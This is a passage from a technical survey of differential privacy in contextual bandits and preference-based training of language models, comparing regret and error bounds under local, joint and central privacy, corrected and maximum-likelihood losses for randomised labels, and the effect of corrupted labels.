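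The average absolute error of this regression is of order d/(ε√T) under local privacy and √(d/T) + d/(εT) under joint privacy. With d = 10 features, T = 1,000,000 users and ε = 0.5, these expressions equal 0.02 and 0.0032, and the privacy term contributes only 0.00002 to the joint figure. The resulting regret is of order √(d⁵T)/ε in the local model and d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε in the joint model.

### Ten features and a million users

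The table below uses d = 10 and ε = 0.5, with all constants and logarithms set to one. These include a factor that depends on δ, which most of these algorithms allow to be slightly above zero.

| Upper bound on regret | Formula | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy, LinUCB | d√T | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint (Shariff and Sheffet) | d√T + d^(3/4)√(T/ε) | 18,000 | 180,000 |
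| Joint, information-weighted regression | d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε | 100,600 | 1,000,600 |
| Local (Zheng and colleagues) | (dT)^(3/4)/ε | 356,000 | 11,200,000 |
| Local, exponential time (Chen and Rakhlin) | √(d³T)/ε | 63,200 | 632,000 |
| Local, information-weighted regression | √(d⁵T)/ε | 632,000 | 6,320,000 |

With information-weighted regression, the local bound is √d/ε times the joint bound, or about 6.3 times. The term containing ε in the joint bound is only about 600 and does not grow with T. Neither bound is tight. The local bound of 632,000 corresponds to a regret of 0.63 per user, with rewards between −1 and 1.

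The faster growth of Zheng and colleagues' T^(3/4) bound also matters only at large T. It stays below the bound for information-weighted regression until T reaches d⁷, which is 10 million users for ten features and 100 trillion for a hundred. Chen and Rakhlin's bound falls below Zheng and colleagues' at d³, or 1,000 users for ten features, but their algorithm is too slow to run at scale.

Under joint privacy, Shariff and Sheffet's older bound is lower than the newer general bound at every T, unless ε is below about 0.004. The newer bound puts the regret due to privacy in a separate term from √T, but its first term has an extra factor of d. When each user has only a few possible actions, a refined version of the joint bound removes that factor. This version is of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)/ε, or about 3,200 for a million users, and its first term matches the best regret possible without privacy.

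### Publishing policies instead of actions

In *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private*, Attias, Levy and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a general class of reward predictors instead of assuming linear rewards. Their algorithm gradually raises the probability of actions with better predicted rewards. It keeps its policy fixed during each batch of users and makes each batch twice as long as the last. Each user's data go into only one private regression, so the privacy loss does not accumulate over the batches. For a finite class F of predictors and A actions, regret is of order √(AT·log|F|)·(1 + 1/√ε). This is a better rate than the K^(3/5) added regret from privacy that He and Zhou found for general reinforcement learning, though for an easier problem with one step per user.

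The guarantee covers the full sequence of predictors and policies that the learner releases, where a policy gives the action probabilities for every possible context. Someone who reads all of these policies still learns little about which context a particular user had. The guarantee does not cover the users' contexts, actions and rewards, which stay with the trusted collector. If the collector published its log of actions, user t's action could still reveal t's context.

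Joint privacy, by contrast, is a guarantee about the actions that other users receive, and it does not by itself make the policy safe to publish. Attias and colleagues derive joint privacy from their own guarantee using the billboard lemma.

They also ran private algorithms on 100 classification datasets, with between 1,000 and 100,000 users each. At ε = 1, gradual policy updates with an exploration bonus performed best, and a version of LinUCB with noisy totals was among the weaker methods. They suggest that gradual updates react less to noise in any single regression. The factor of 1/√ε in their regret bound comes from an analysis based on squared error, so it may not be necessary.

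### The part of the gap that is proved

Comparing upper bounds cannot show that locally private algorithms must do worse than jointly private ones. Every locally private algorithm is also jointly private, so Chen and Rakhlin's local bound of 63,200 also holds in the joint model, where it is lower than the 100,600 for information-weighted regression. Proving a gap requires a lower bound for all locally private algorithms that exceeds an upper bound for some jointly private one.

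Richard's tabular lower bound for hidden states also applies to linear bandits, because a table with two actions and d/2 states is a linear problem with d features. For small ε, the bound is of order d√T/ε. The joint upper bound for a few actions is √(dT) + d^(3/2)/ε. With enough users, local regret must therefore be higher than joint regret by a factor of order √d/ε, and more data cannot remove this gap. In the example, the two bounds are about 14,000 and 3,200, though the missing constants could change the comparison at that size.

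The penalty that grew as T^(1/4) came from weak algorithms and the use of squared error. So did the factor of 1/√ε on √T under joint privacy, at least when contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Shariff and Sheffet's algorithm also works when an adversary chooses the contexts, a case that information-weighted regression does not cover. For adversarial contexts and generalised linear rewards, *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound of order d√T/√ε under joint privacy, so privacy still multiplies the √T term by 1/√ε.

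*What Is the Complexity of Joint Differential Privacy in Linear Contextual Bandits?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) shows that joint privacy unavoidably adds some regret, with a lower bound of order √(dT·log A) + d/(ε + δ). With few actions, the privacy term is known to within a factor of √d, which is the difference between about 20 and 63 in the example. In the local model, the lower bound of d√T/ε and Chen and Rakhlin's upper bound also differ by a factor of √d.

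Much of the difficulty comes from hiding the context. The earlier paper *Concentrated Differential Privacy for Bandits* (Azize and Basu, 2023) studied a trusted collector with private rewards and public contexts. The matrix V then needs no noise, and the paper showed that privacy adds only about d²/ε to regret, up to logarithmic factors. In the local model with public contexts, the device randomises only the reward. LinUCB can treat the result as an ordinary noisy reward, and its regret bound rises by a factor of order 1/ε without the additional √d.

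## Estimating a reward function from pairwise labels

Training a reward model on a fixed set of labels is easier than bandit learning because the developer doesn't have to choose actions while still learning. It is also easier if the prompts and responses are public, because then only one bit per comparison needs protection. Chowdhury and colleagues studied the simplest version of this task, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They found that, as in the tabular case, local privacy multiplies the estimation error by a factor close to c(ε), while privacy with a trusted collector adds a term that shrinks faster than the sampling error. Later work overturned their conclusion about the standard training loss. When labellers mostly agree, the local factor exceeds c(ε) by an amount that can be calculated directly.

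### A linear reward

As in a linear bandit, each prompt and response has d known features, and the developer has to learn the weights θ\*. The features could, for instance, be the numbers that a pre-trained language model outputs without its last layer. The weights then take the place of the missing layer. For each comparison, let x be the features of response 1 minus those of response 2. The reward gap is then x·θ\*, and under the Bradley–Terry model a labeller prefers response 1 with probability

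p = σ(x·θ\*).

Without privacy, this is ordinary logistic regression. As in the bandit problem with public contexts, the matrix that measures coverage needs no noise.

Chowdhury and colleagues measure error in two ways. The prediction error is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps over the comparisons in the dataset. The weight error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, and it is harder to keep small because it also counts directions in which the compared responses hardly differ. To bound the weight error, they assume good coverage, meaning that the average squared component of x in every direction is at least some constant κ. They also assume that feature vectors have length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, so no reward gap exceeds G = 2LB. Without privacy, the prediction error from n labels is of order √(d/n), which is about 0.03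 for d = 10 features and n = 10,000 labels if the constants are one.

### Training on flipped labels

Let α = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) be the chance that randomised response reports the true label. A report then favours response 1 with probability

p̃ = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p).

Suppose the developer trains on the reports as if no labels had been flipped. At ε = 1, α is 0.73. With a true reward gap of 0.8, 69% of labellers prefer response 1 but only 59% of reports favour it, and a model that fits this share learns a gap of 0.35. A true gap of 3 shrinks to 0.89. However large the true gap, the share of reports favouring the higher-reward response cannot exceed 73%, so the fitted gap cannot exceed 1, the value of ε. Large gaps shrink by a bigger factor than small ones, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not recover the true gaps. *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*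 (2024) makes the same point about ranking a list of items, where the comparisons no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model after randomised response.

### A loss that cancels the flips

Chowdhury and colleagues' solution is to correct the loss. Let ℓ(1) and ℓ(2) be the ordinary losses, −log of the model's probability, for a labeller who prefers response 1 and response 2. If the report favours response 1, the corrected loss is

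αℓ(1) − (1 − α)ℓ(2),

and if it favours response 2, ℓ(1) and ℓ(2) swap places. Now suppose that the labeller truly prefers response 1. The device reports this with probability α and the opposite with probability 1 − α, so the average corrected loss is

α[αℓ(1) − (1 − α)ℓ(2)] + (1 − α)[αℓ(2) − (1 − α)ℓ(1)].

The terms in ℓ(2), the loss for the false label, cancel, leaving [α² − (1 − α)²]ℓ(1) = (2α − 1)ℓ(1), the ordinary loss for the true label times a constant. The constant does not affect which weights minimise the average loss, so with enough reports the developer recovers the weights that raw labels would give.

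As a check, suppose a model scores response 1 higher than response 2 by 0.8. The ordinary loss is then 0.37 if the label favours response 1 and 1.17 if it favours response 2. At ε = 1, the corrected loss is −0.04 after a report for response 1 and 0.76 after a report for response 2. If the labeller truly prefers response 1, these reports have probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, so the average corrected loss is 0.17, which is 2α − 1 = 0.46 times the ordinary loss of 0.37.

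The factor c(ε) enters through the shape of the loss. In ordinary logistic regression, each label moves the weights in proportion to (y − p)x, where y is 1 if response 1 won and 0 otherwise. With the corrected loss, each report ỹ moves them in proportion to (ỹ − p̃)x. The random part of this movement is about as large as before, but the curvature of the loss is only 2α − 1 times as large. The error of the estimate is roughly the random error in the gradient divided by the curvature, so it grows by 1/(2α − 1) = c(ε). The resulting bound on prediction error is of order

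c(ε)·√(d/n)/γ,

where γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)) is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical on a large dataset, so Chowdhury and colleagues also analyse a version that makes a single pass through the reports, taking one gradient step for each. The error in its estimated weights contains the same factor c(ε). They extend the method to labellers who pick the best of K responses. The device then reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other responses at random. The factor becomes (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which at ε = 1 is 2.2 for two responses and 3.3 for four.

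### The limit for any local method

No local method can do much better. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the squared prediction error is at least of order

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n),

so privacy adds an error of order √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1).

The proof extends the two-worlds argument from the tabular case to many worlds. It starts from a list of possible weight vectors. The number of vectors grows exponentially with d, and the reward gaps under any two of them differ by about Δ. The n raw labels provide at most nΔ² of evidence for telling two of these vectors apart. Because the list is so long, the developer needs evidence of order d to pick the right vector, and so cannot detect differences of order √(d/n). Randomisation multiplies the evidence by at most (e^ε − 1)², so the developer also cannot detect differences of order √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1) from randomised labels.

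The lower bound and the bound for the corrected loss depend on d and n in the same way. Their ε terms have different forms but stay within a factor of √5 (about 2.2) of each other at every ε. No local method can therefore improve on the corrected loss, except in constants and the dependence on γ.

### Maximum likelihood on randomised labels

A developer can also account for the flips by keeping the ordinary log loss and replacing p with p̃, the probability of the reported label. This more standard approach is maximum likelihood for the randomised labels. Chowdhury and colleagues tried it first but abandoned it. They could bound its error only when ε exceeded a threshold that grows with the largest reward gap, which rules out the small values of ε that give strong privacy.

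The proof by Chowdhury and colleagues needed the loss to curve upwards for every report, which this loss does not always do. Suppose the model's predicted lead for response 1 is more than ε/2 and a report favours response 2. Under the model, the report is quite likely to be a flip, so each further increase in the lead adds less to the loss, and the loss curves downwards. They also argued that this loss was unsuitable because randomisation shrinks the log-odds of the labels. But the formula for p̃ already accounts for the shrinkage, and in their own proof the average gradient is zero at the true weights.

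In December 2025, Weng and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, showed that the loss is sound and the problem lay in the proof. The reports follow their own probability model, with p̃ in place of p, so a standard theorem about maximum likelihood applies to them directly, without using curvature. For a logistic model with d features, the theorem bounds the average squared error in p̃ by order d/n, up to logarithms. Since p̃ is a linear function of p with slope 2α − 1, any error in p is c(ε) times the error in p̃. The bound on the average squared error in p is therefore of order c(ε)²·d/n at every ε, with no threshold. Converting this into a bound on the error in reward gaps again multiplies it by a factor that is exponential in the largest reward.

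The guarantee applies to the weights that minimise the loss exactly. The maximum-likelihood loss need not be convex, so an optimiser could stop at a worse solution. The corrected loss avoids this problem in a linear model, where it is convex, but neither loss is convex in the parameters when the whole reward model is a neural network. A model flexible enough to fit every report separately can also push the corrected loss towards minus infinity by making its predicted gaps ever larger. The maximum-likelihood loss for a report never falls below −log α, which is 0.31 at ε = 1.

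### Clear-cut comparisons lose the most information

The bounds hide the fact that local privacy costs more when labellers mostly agree, as it does for estimating a single share. Fisher information gives the exact penalty for a reward gap. It measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible outcomes respond to an unknown quantity, and with many observations the lowest achievable variance is one divided by the total information. For an outcome that occurs with probability q, the information about a reward gap z is

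(dq/dz)² / [q(1 − q)].

For a raw label, q is p. The slope of the logistic function is dp/dz = p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). For a randomised label, q is p̃ = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p, and its slope is (2α − 1)p(1 − p). The information is then (2α − 1)²p²(1 − p)²/[p̃(1 − p̃)]. Dividing this by p(1 − p) gives the fraction of the information that survives randomisation:

(2α − 1)² · p(1 − p) / [p̃(1 − p̃)].

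This is the same fraction as for estimating a share, so it equals 1/c(ε)² when p is 0.5 and is smaller for any other p. At ε = 1, a label keeps about 1/4.7 of its information if p is 0.5 but only about 1/11 if p is 0.9. The inverse of the fraction is the number of randomised labels a developer needs to replace one raw label.

| p, chance that the better response wins | Reward gap | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
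|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 16.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 19.7 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 44.5 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 397 | 94 | 19.3 | 2.9 |

When labellers nearly all agree, the size of the gap is estimated mainly from how often someone dissents, and a flipped label is indistinguishable from real dissent. At p = 0.9 and ε = 1, 32% of reports favour the less popular response, and about three quarters of those are flips.

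The same fractions apply to estimates of the weights, because randomisation does not change x. The overall penalty for a dataset lies between the penalties for its closest and most clear-cut comparisons. So c(ε)² is the lowest possible multiple, and the true multiple approaches it only if nearly all the comparisons are close.

Fisher information also gives a reason to prefer maximum likelihood to the corrected loss. Maximum likelihood weights each report by p(1 − p)/[p̃(1 − p̃)], so at ε = 1 a comparison with p = 0.9 gets 42% of the weight of an even one. The corrected loss weights all reports equally, even those that are mostly noise. Maximum likelihood is therefore at least as precise when there are many labels. For example, in a one-feature model where half the comparisons have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3, the corrected loss needs about 28% more labels to reach the same precision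 at ε = 1.

### One draw of noise with a trusted collector

A trusted collector can train on the raw labels and add noise only once. Chowdhury and colleagues do this by objective perturbation, which means adding noise to the training objective before minimising it. The collector draws a random vector w with d Gaussian entries and finds the weights θ that minimise

(sum of the ordinary losses) + (β/2)‖θ‖² + w·θ.

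The β term keeps the weights from growing too large, and the w term tilts the objective in a random direction. Each entry of w has standard deviation L√(8 log(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε.

The gradient of the objective is zero at the minimum, so anyone who sees the final weights and knows all the other labels can work out what w must have been for each of labeller i's two possible preferences. These two values of w differ by x, which has length at most 2L. The Gaussian noise is large enough to make both values almost equally likely, so the observer learns little about labeller i's label. This argument works only if the difference doesn't depend on w. That condition holds for label privacy, but Chowdhury and colleagues found that a general proof by Kifer, Smith and Thakurta from 2012 had overlooked it.

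The bound on weight error is of order

(L/κγ) · [1/√n + √(d·log(1/δ))/(εn)].

The first term in the brackets is the sampling error. The second is the error added by the privacy noise, which is of order √d/(εn) apart from the logarithm. It contains √d because w has d random entries, and 1/n because one draw of noise is spread over n labels.

The corresponding lower bound helps explain why the penalty shrinks faster under central privacy than under local privacy. If one of the weights changes by Δ, preference probabilities shift by about Δ, and about nΔ of the n labels change. A centrally private output cannot respond reliably to fewer than about 1/ε changed labels, so it cannot reliably reveal a weight change of about 1/(εn). Across d weights, these errors combine to √d/(εn). Under local privacy, the smallest detectable change shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

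### When the central penalty becomes small

The two terms in the central bound are equal when

n = d·log(1/δ)/ε².

With more labels than this, the privacy noise is smaller than the sampling error. The table gives this number for δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Features, d | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,800 | 553 | 138 |
| 100 | 138,000 | 5,530 | 1,380 |
| 4,096 | 5,660,000 | 226,000 | 56,600 |

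With ten times as many labels as the table gives, the noise raises the total error by only about 5%.

These figures leave out constants that raise every entry in the table by a factor of about 8.5, because the variance of the noise that guarantees privacy is proportional to 8 log(2/δ) + 4ε rather than log(1/δ). With ten features, ε = 0.5, close comparisons, and feature differences that have the maximum length and cover all directions equally, the crossover is at about 4,700 labels. With 10,000 labels, the central noise raises the error by about 21%, while randomised response multiplies it by 4.1. With a million labels, the increase from central noise falls to 0.2%, but randomised response still multiplies the error by 4.1.

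With 4,096 features, the crossover is at 1.9 million labels by the same calculation. Below about 123,000 labels, this central estimator is less accurate than randomised response, which the collector could use instead. A developer with many features and a modest number of labels may therefore gain little from central privacy, at least with this estimator.

The fast decline of the central penalty also depends on coverage. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their central bound on prediction error without using κ, and its privacy term, of order (d·log(1/δ))^(1/4)/√(εn), shrinks no faster than the sampling error. This is because even a single draw of noise can hide a direction that very few comparisons cover, as with rare feature vectors in the bandit problem.

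### Simulations

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the three estimators (non-private, central and local) on synthetic data with 3, 5 or 10 features and between 1,000 and 10,000 labels. They drew the features and the true weights from standard Gaussian distributions, tested ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with δ = 0.001, and repeated each run 100 times. Every estimator's weight error fell as the number of labels grew. The error was lowest for the non-private estimator, higher for the central one and highest for the local one. The paper shows plots only for the five-feature case.

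This ordering agrees with the theory, but the experiment is too small and artificial to show how large the gap would be in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues call it a proof of concept and did not tune any settings. All three estimators used gradient steps with the same learning rate of 0.1. The corrected loss's gradients are on average 2α − 1 times the usual size, or 5% at ε = 0.1, so the local estimator learned about 20 times more slowly. Some of its error at that ε may therefore reflect unfinished training. The privacy proof for the central estimator covers only the exact minimum, whereas gradient steps give an approximate one, which would need some extra noise to have the same guarantee.

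The simulated comparisons were probably more clear-cut than many real ones. With five Gaussian features and Gaussian weights, the reward gap has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and at a gap of that size the better response is preferred 96% of the time. Randomised response destroys a larger share of the information in clear-cut comparisons than in close ones, so the simulation may overstate the local penalty for datasets with closer choices.

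### Dimension and reward size

Two factors separate the upper and lower bounds. The first affects only the central model. Even with the best possible coverage, κ is of order L²/d, so the privacy term in the upper bound is larger than the one in the lower bound by a factor of order d. This gap hardly matters for ten features once there are many thousands of labels, because even the upper bound on the privacy term is then small, but it matters a great deal for thousands of features. A better central estimator might need far fewer labels than the table suggests, or a stronger lower bound might show that that many are necessary. Chowdhury and colleagues leave this question open.

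The other factor is 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap G. It is about 9.5 for G = 2, 57 for G = 4 and 405 for G = 6. It appears in the upper bounds for all three estimators but in none of the lower bounds. The logistic function is nearly flat at large gaps, so a big change in reward barely changes the labels. For example, the reward gap has to grow by 0.7 to raise the chance of winning from 98% to 99%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis of the log loss might weaken the exponential dependence. Weng and colleagues' bound for maximum likelihood still has this dependence.

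The Fisher calculation shows that for some datasets no better proof can remove the dependence on the reward gap, and that local privacy makes the dependence worse. Suppose that all the comparisons have the same gap. If it rises from 2 to 4, the number of labels needed to estimate it with the same precision grows about 6 times with raw labels and about 32 times with labels randomised at ε = 1. The bounds apply the largest possible gap to every comparison, so they are too pessimistic when only a few comparisons have a gap that large.

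## Training a policy offline on randomised labels, some of them false

Developers train a reward model to obtain a good policy, which here means a rule for how often a language model gives each response to a prompt. In offline training, they work from a fixed set of comparisons. The harm from an error in the reward model depends on which responses the policy favours and on what the developer wants to maximise. Two common objectives lead to very different formulas for the suboptimality gap, but under both, local privacy requires about c(ε)² times as many labels. False labels add another loss that more labels do not remove, and local privacy can magnify it.

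### How reward errors affect the policy

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average reward that the model predicts for it. Suppose the developer chooses the policy π̂ with the highest predicted reward. Its gap from the best policy π\* is

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted reward. The gap is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the reward of π\* plus the amount by which it overestimates that of π̂. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) bounds this sum by twice the weight error for a linear reward with features of length at most 1.

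Overrating a response is more dangerous than underrating it, because choosing responses with the highest predicted reward tends to select those that the reward model overrates. The compared responses usually come from a reference policy, which is the language model before preference training. A reward model can be badly wrong on responses this policy rarely gives, even if it is accurate on those the policy usually gives.

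One measure of coverage is the average of π\*(a)/π_ref(a) over the best policy's responses a, where π\* is the best policy and π_ref is the reference policy. If this average is C, the typical error on the best policy's responses is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. For example, if the best policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 4% of the time, C is 25 and the error can be five times as large.

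A developer can guard against overrating by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from every predicted reward. This is called pessimism, and it makes the last bracket negative or zero with high probability, so the data only need to cover the best policy well. Without pessimism, the data need to cover every policy the developer might choose. Zhou and colleagues identify this as the key difference between pessimistic RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference labels without a separate reward model.

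Randomising the labels does not change coverage, because the prompts and responses are public. The factors for coverage and randomisation multiply in the error bound. With C = 25 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 5 × 4.1, or about 20 times what it would be with perfect coverage and raw labels.

### Maximising plain reward

For a linear reward, Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap in plain reward under local privacy is of order c(ε)/√n, times factors for coverage, the number of features and the largest reward. When ε is small, c(ε) is of order 1/(e^ε − 1). The factor c(ε) matches Chowdhury and colleagues' lower bound for estimating the weights.

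Weng and colleagues obtain the same rate for general classes of policies with an algorithm called PrivχPO. It builds on DPO, which treats

λ log u, where u = π(a)/π_ref(a),

as the policy's implied reward for response a. The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages moves away from the reference policy. DPO puts the difference between two implied rewards through the logistic function to get P, the predicted probability of the observed label, and minimises −log P.

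A variant of DPO called χPO replaces λ log u with λ(u + log u). Making a response 25 times as likely as under the reference policy raises its implied reward by 3.2λ in DPO and by 27λ in χPO. It therefore takes much stronger evidence to shift the policy towards a rare response, which has the same effect as pessimism.

PrivχPO changes one line of χPO. It replaces −log P with

−log[(2α − 1)P + (1 − α)],

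where α is again the chance that randomised response reports the true label. At ε = 0.5 the expression in brackets is about 0.24P + 0.38. This is the maximum-likelihood correction for reward models, applied to a policy. The resulting gap is of order c(ε)·√(log|Π|/n), times a factor for coverage and reward size, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a linear reward model, log|Π| is roughly the number of features.

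### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice, developers often maximise reward minus a penalty,

J(π) − λ·KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used here to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The best policy for this objective gives each response with probability proportional to π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/λ). It shifts gradually towards better responses instead of always choosing the best one.

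For this objective, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* gives a locally private algorithm whose gap is of order c(ε)²/(λn), times factors for coverage, reward size and the complexity of the reward model. When ε is small, the gap scales with ε and n as 1/((e^ε − 1)²n). The algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood on the randomised labels, subtracts an uncertainty margin and computes the policy from the formula above.

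The faster rate comes from the curvature of the objective. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and λ = 1. If the reward model overrates response 1 by 0.1, the policy gives it 52.5% of the time and the objective falls by 0.00125. If the error is 0.2, the policy gives it 55% of the time and the objective falls by 0.005. Doubling the error quadruples the fall because the objective is flat at its maximum and curves downwards on either side.

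Plain reward has no such curvature. Suppose response 1 is better by 0.1, but a reward error slightly larger than 0.1 makes response 2 look better. The policy then always gives response 2 and loses the full 0.1. The worst loss is therefore proportional to the reward error, which shrinks like c(ε)/√n, whereas the loss under the penalised objective is proportional to the square of that error, c(ε)²/n.

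The faster rate needs enough data. The paper's lower bound for any locally private method is the smaller of

CM/(λ(e^ε − 1)²n) and √(CM)/((e^ε − 1)√n),

where M measures the complexity of the reward model and C is now the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. The first expression becomes the smaller one when n exceeds CM/(λ²(e^ε − 1)²). With C = 25, M = 10, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, that takes about 59,000 labels if the constants are one. Beyond that point, the upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on n and ε for ε up to about 1.

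### Why the two rates are not comparable

A gap of 1/n shrinks faster than one of 1/√n, but it measures distance from a different target. Suppose response 1 has a reward 1 higher than response 2, the reference policy gives both responses equally often, and λ = 1. The best policy for the penalised objective then gives response 1 only 73% of the time. Its penalised gap is zero, but it earns 0.27 less plain reward than a policy that always gives response 1, and collecting more labels does not change this.

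Reducing λ brings the two targets closer together but increases the bound on the penalised gap, which contains 1/λ. If that bound is Ac(ε)²/(λn), then the gap in plain reward is at most

Ac(ε)²/(λn) + λK,

where K is the divergence of the best plain-reward policy from the reference policy. Treating A as fixed, the best choice of λ makes this 2c(ε)·√(AK/n). The faster rate for the penalised objective thus turns back into the slower rate for plain reward.

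The penalised objective needs the same proportional increase in data as the plain reward, even though the privacy factor is squared in its bound. At ε = 0.5 and a fixed number of labels, local privacy multiplies the bound on the plain-reward gap by 4.1 and the bound on the penalised gap by 16.7. The first bound shrinks like 1/√n and the second like 1/n, so the effective sample size is n/c(ε)² in both cases, and restoring either bound takes about 17 times as many labels.

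### The same objectives with a trusted collector

For plain reward, *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a central algorithm that protects the prompts and responses as well as the labels. It scores each candidate policy by L(π), the sum of squared differences between the policy's predictions and the ±1 labels. It then picks a policy at random with probability proportional to e^(−εL(π)/8). Changing one record changes L by at most 4, so each exponential changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum used to normalise them also changes by at most that factor, so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives ε-differential privacy.

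The resulting gap is of order (1 + 1/√ε)·√(log|Π|/n), so the bound does not show the central model's privacy penalty vanishing relative to the non-private error as n grows. The algorithm has to sample from all the candidate policies, which is impractical for a large class. Zhou and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark.

The factor of 1/√ε may only reflect the method of proof, which bounds the squared error and then takes its square root. The same step led to an overestimate of the privacy penalty in linear bandits. For a linear reward with good coverage in every direction, two earlier results give a tighter bound. The policy gap is at most twice the weight error, and the privacy term in the weight error of Chowdhury and colleagues' central estimator shrinks like 1/(εn), so the central penalty becomes negligible in this case.

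For the penalised objective, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* also finds an added cost. The collector trains a linear reward model with noisy gradient steps and derives the policy from it, which uses no further privacy budget. The gap is of order

(1/λ)·[d/n + d/(n²ε²)],

again leaving out logarithms. The second term is the square of a reward error of √d/(εn). For fixed λ, the paper's lower bound for central algorithms has the same two terms once n exceeds both d and d/ε, up to constants.

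The table shows how much privacy multiplies these bounds with 10,000 labels, with the remaining constants set to one.

| Objective and privacy model | Factor | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward, central (Zhou and colleagues) | 1 + 1/√ε | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Plain reward, local (Weng and colleagues) | c(ε) | 20 | 4.1 |
| Penalised reward, central (*Decoupled Reward Modeling*) | 1 + 1/(ε²n) | 1.01 | 1.0004 |
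| Penalised reward, local (*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF*) | c(ε)² | 401 | 16.7 |

The central-model figures for penalised reward are too low. They imply that privacy noise falls below sampling error at 1/ε² labels, regardless of the number of features, because the bound treats coverage as a constant. But coverage has to shrink as the number of features grows. The crossover for reward estimation, d·log(1/δ)/ε², includes that effect. With ten features and δ = 10⁻⁶, it would raise the two figures to about 2.4 and 1.06, still far below the local-model figures.

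As in reward estimation, the central penalty falls this fast only if the comparisons cover every direction. Otherwise the privacy term typically shrinks only like 1/n.

Simulations in the same paper suggest that where the collector adds the noise also matters. With seven features, 1,000 labels, ε = 1 and λ = 2, the average gap was 0.024 when only reward training was private and 0.059 when the collector split the data between private reward training and private policy training. DPO with noisy gradients had a gap of 0.270, which is 4.8 times that of the reference policy, so private DPO made the policy much worse than no training. With a weaker penalty, λ = 1, DPO did about as well as the private reward model.

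### Does the penalty itself provide privacy?

A policy trained with the KL penalty gives random responses, and differential privacy requires randomness. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that a collector may therefore not need to add noise. Suppose changing one label moves every fitted reward by at most Δ. Each weight π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/λ) then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/λ), and so does their sum. A response's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/λ), and one sampled response is private at ε = 2Δ/λ.

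One label has little influence when there are many labels and good coverage. Zhang and colleagues derive a guarantee of

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B))·kd/(λn),

where B is the maximum length of the weight vector and k is a constant that is smaller when coverage is better. With B = 1, k = 1, ten features, 10,000 labels and λ = 0.1, ε is about 0.17.

That figure covers the label behind one response to one prompt. Each further response adds to ε, which by simple addition reaches about 17 after a hundred responses. The result gives no useful protection against someone who can query the model freely or who obtains its weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than making the policy itself private, which allows unlimited sampling.

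The result also requires the data to cover every direction, which a developer can check without using the labels, and it assumes that training finds the exact optimal policy. If training instead gives every response a log-probability within τ of its value under the optimal policy, the guarantee weakens by 2τ, but such a bound is hard to establish for a language model. The penalty therefore does not remove the need for noise in a model that many people will use.

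### False labels before and after randomisation

So far, every error in the labels has come from randomised response, whose flip rate the developer knows. A label can also be false because someone clicked the wrong button, software recorded the choice incorrectly or an attacker falsified it to change the model. Weng and colleagues assume that each label has a probability f of coming from some other, arbitrary source unknown to the developer.

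The effect of corruption depends on whether it happens before or after randomisation. If it happens before, the device receives a false label in place of the true one and randomises it as usual. If it happens after, the device randomises the true label, and a false report then replaces the result.

A simple average shows the difference. Let a preference for response A count as +1 and a preference for response B as −1. Suppose people are evenly split, so the true average is zero, but 2% of labels are false and favour A. If the corruption comes before randomisation, it moves the average to 0.02. At ε = 0.5, randomised response shrinks this to about 0.005, and the developer's correction multiplies it by c(ε) = 4.1, returning it to 0.02. If the corruption comes after randomisation, the average of the reports is 0.02. Randomisation has not shrunk this bias, but the correction still multiplies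 it by 4.1, giving an estimate of 0.08. The developer would therefore estimate that 51% of people prefer A in the first case and 54% in the second, when the true figure is 50%.

More labels do not reduce the bias caused by corruption after randomisation. With 10,000 labels, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.04 and a bias of about 0.08. With a million labels, the standard error falls to 0.004 but the bias is still 0.08, about 20 times as large.

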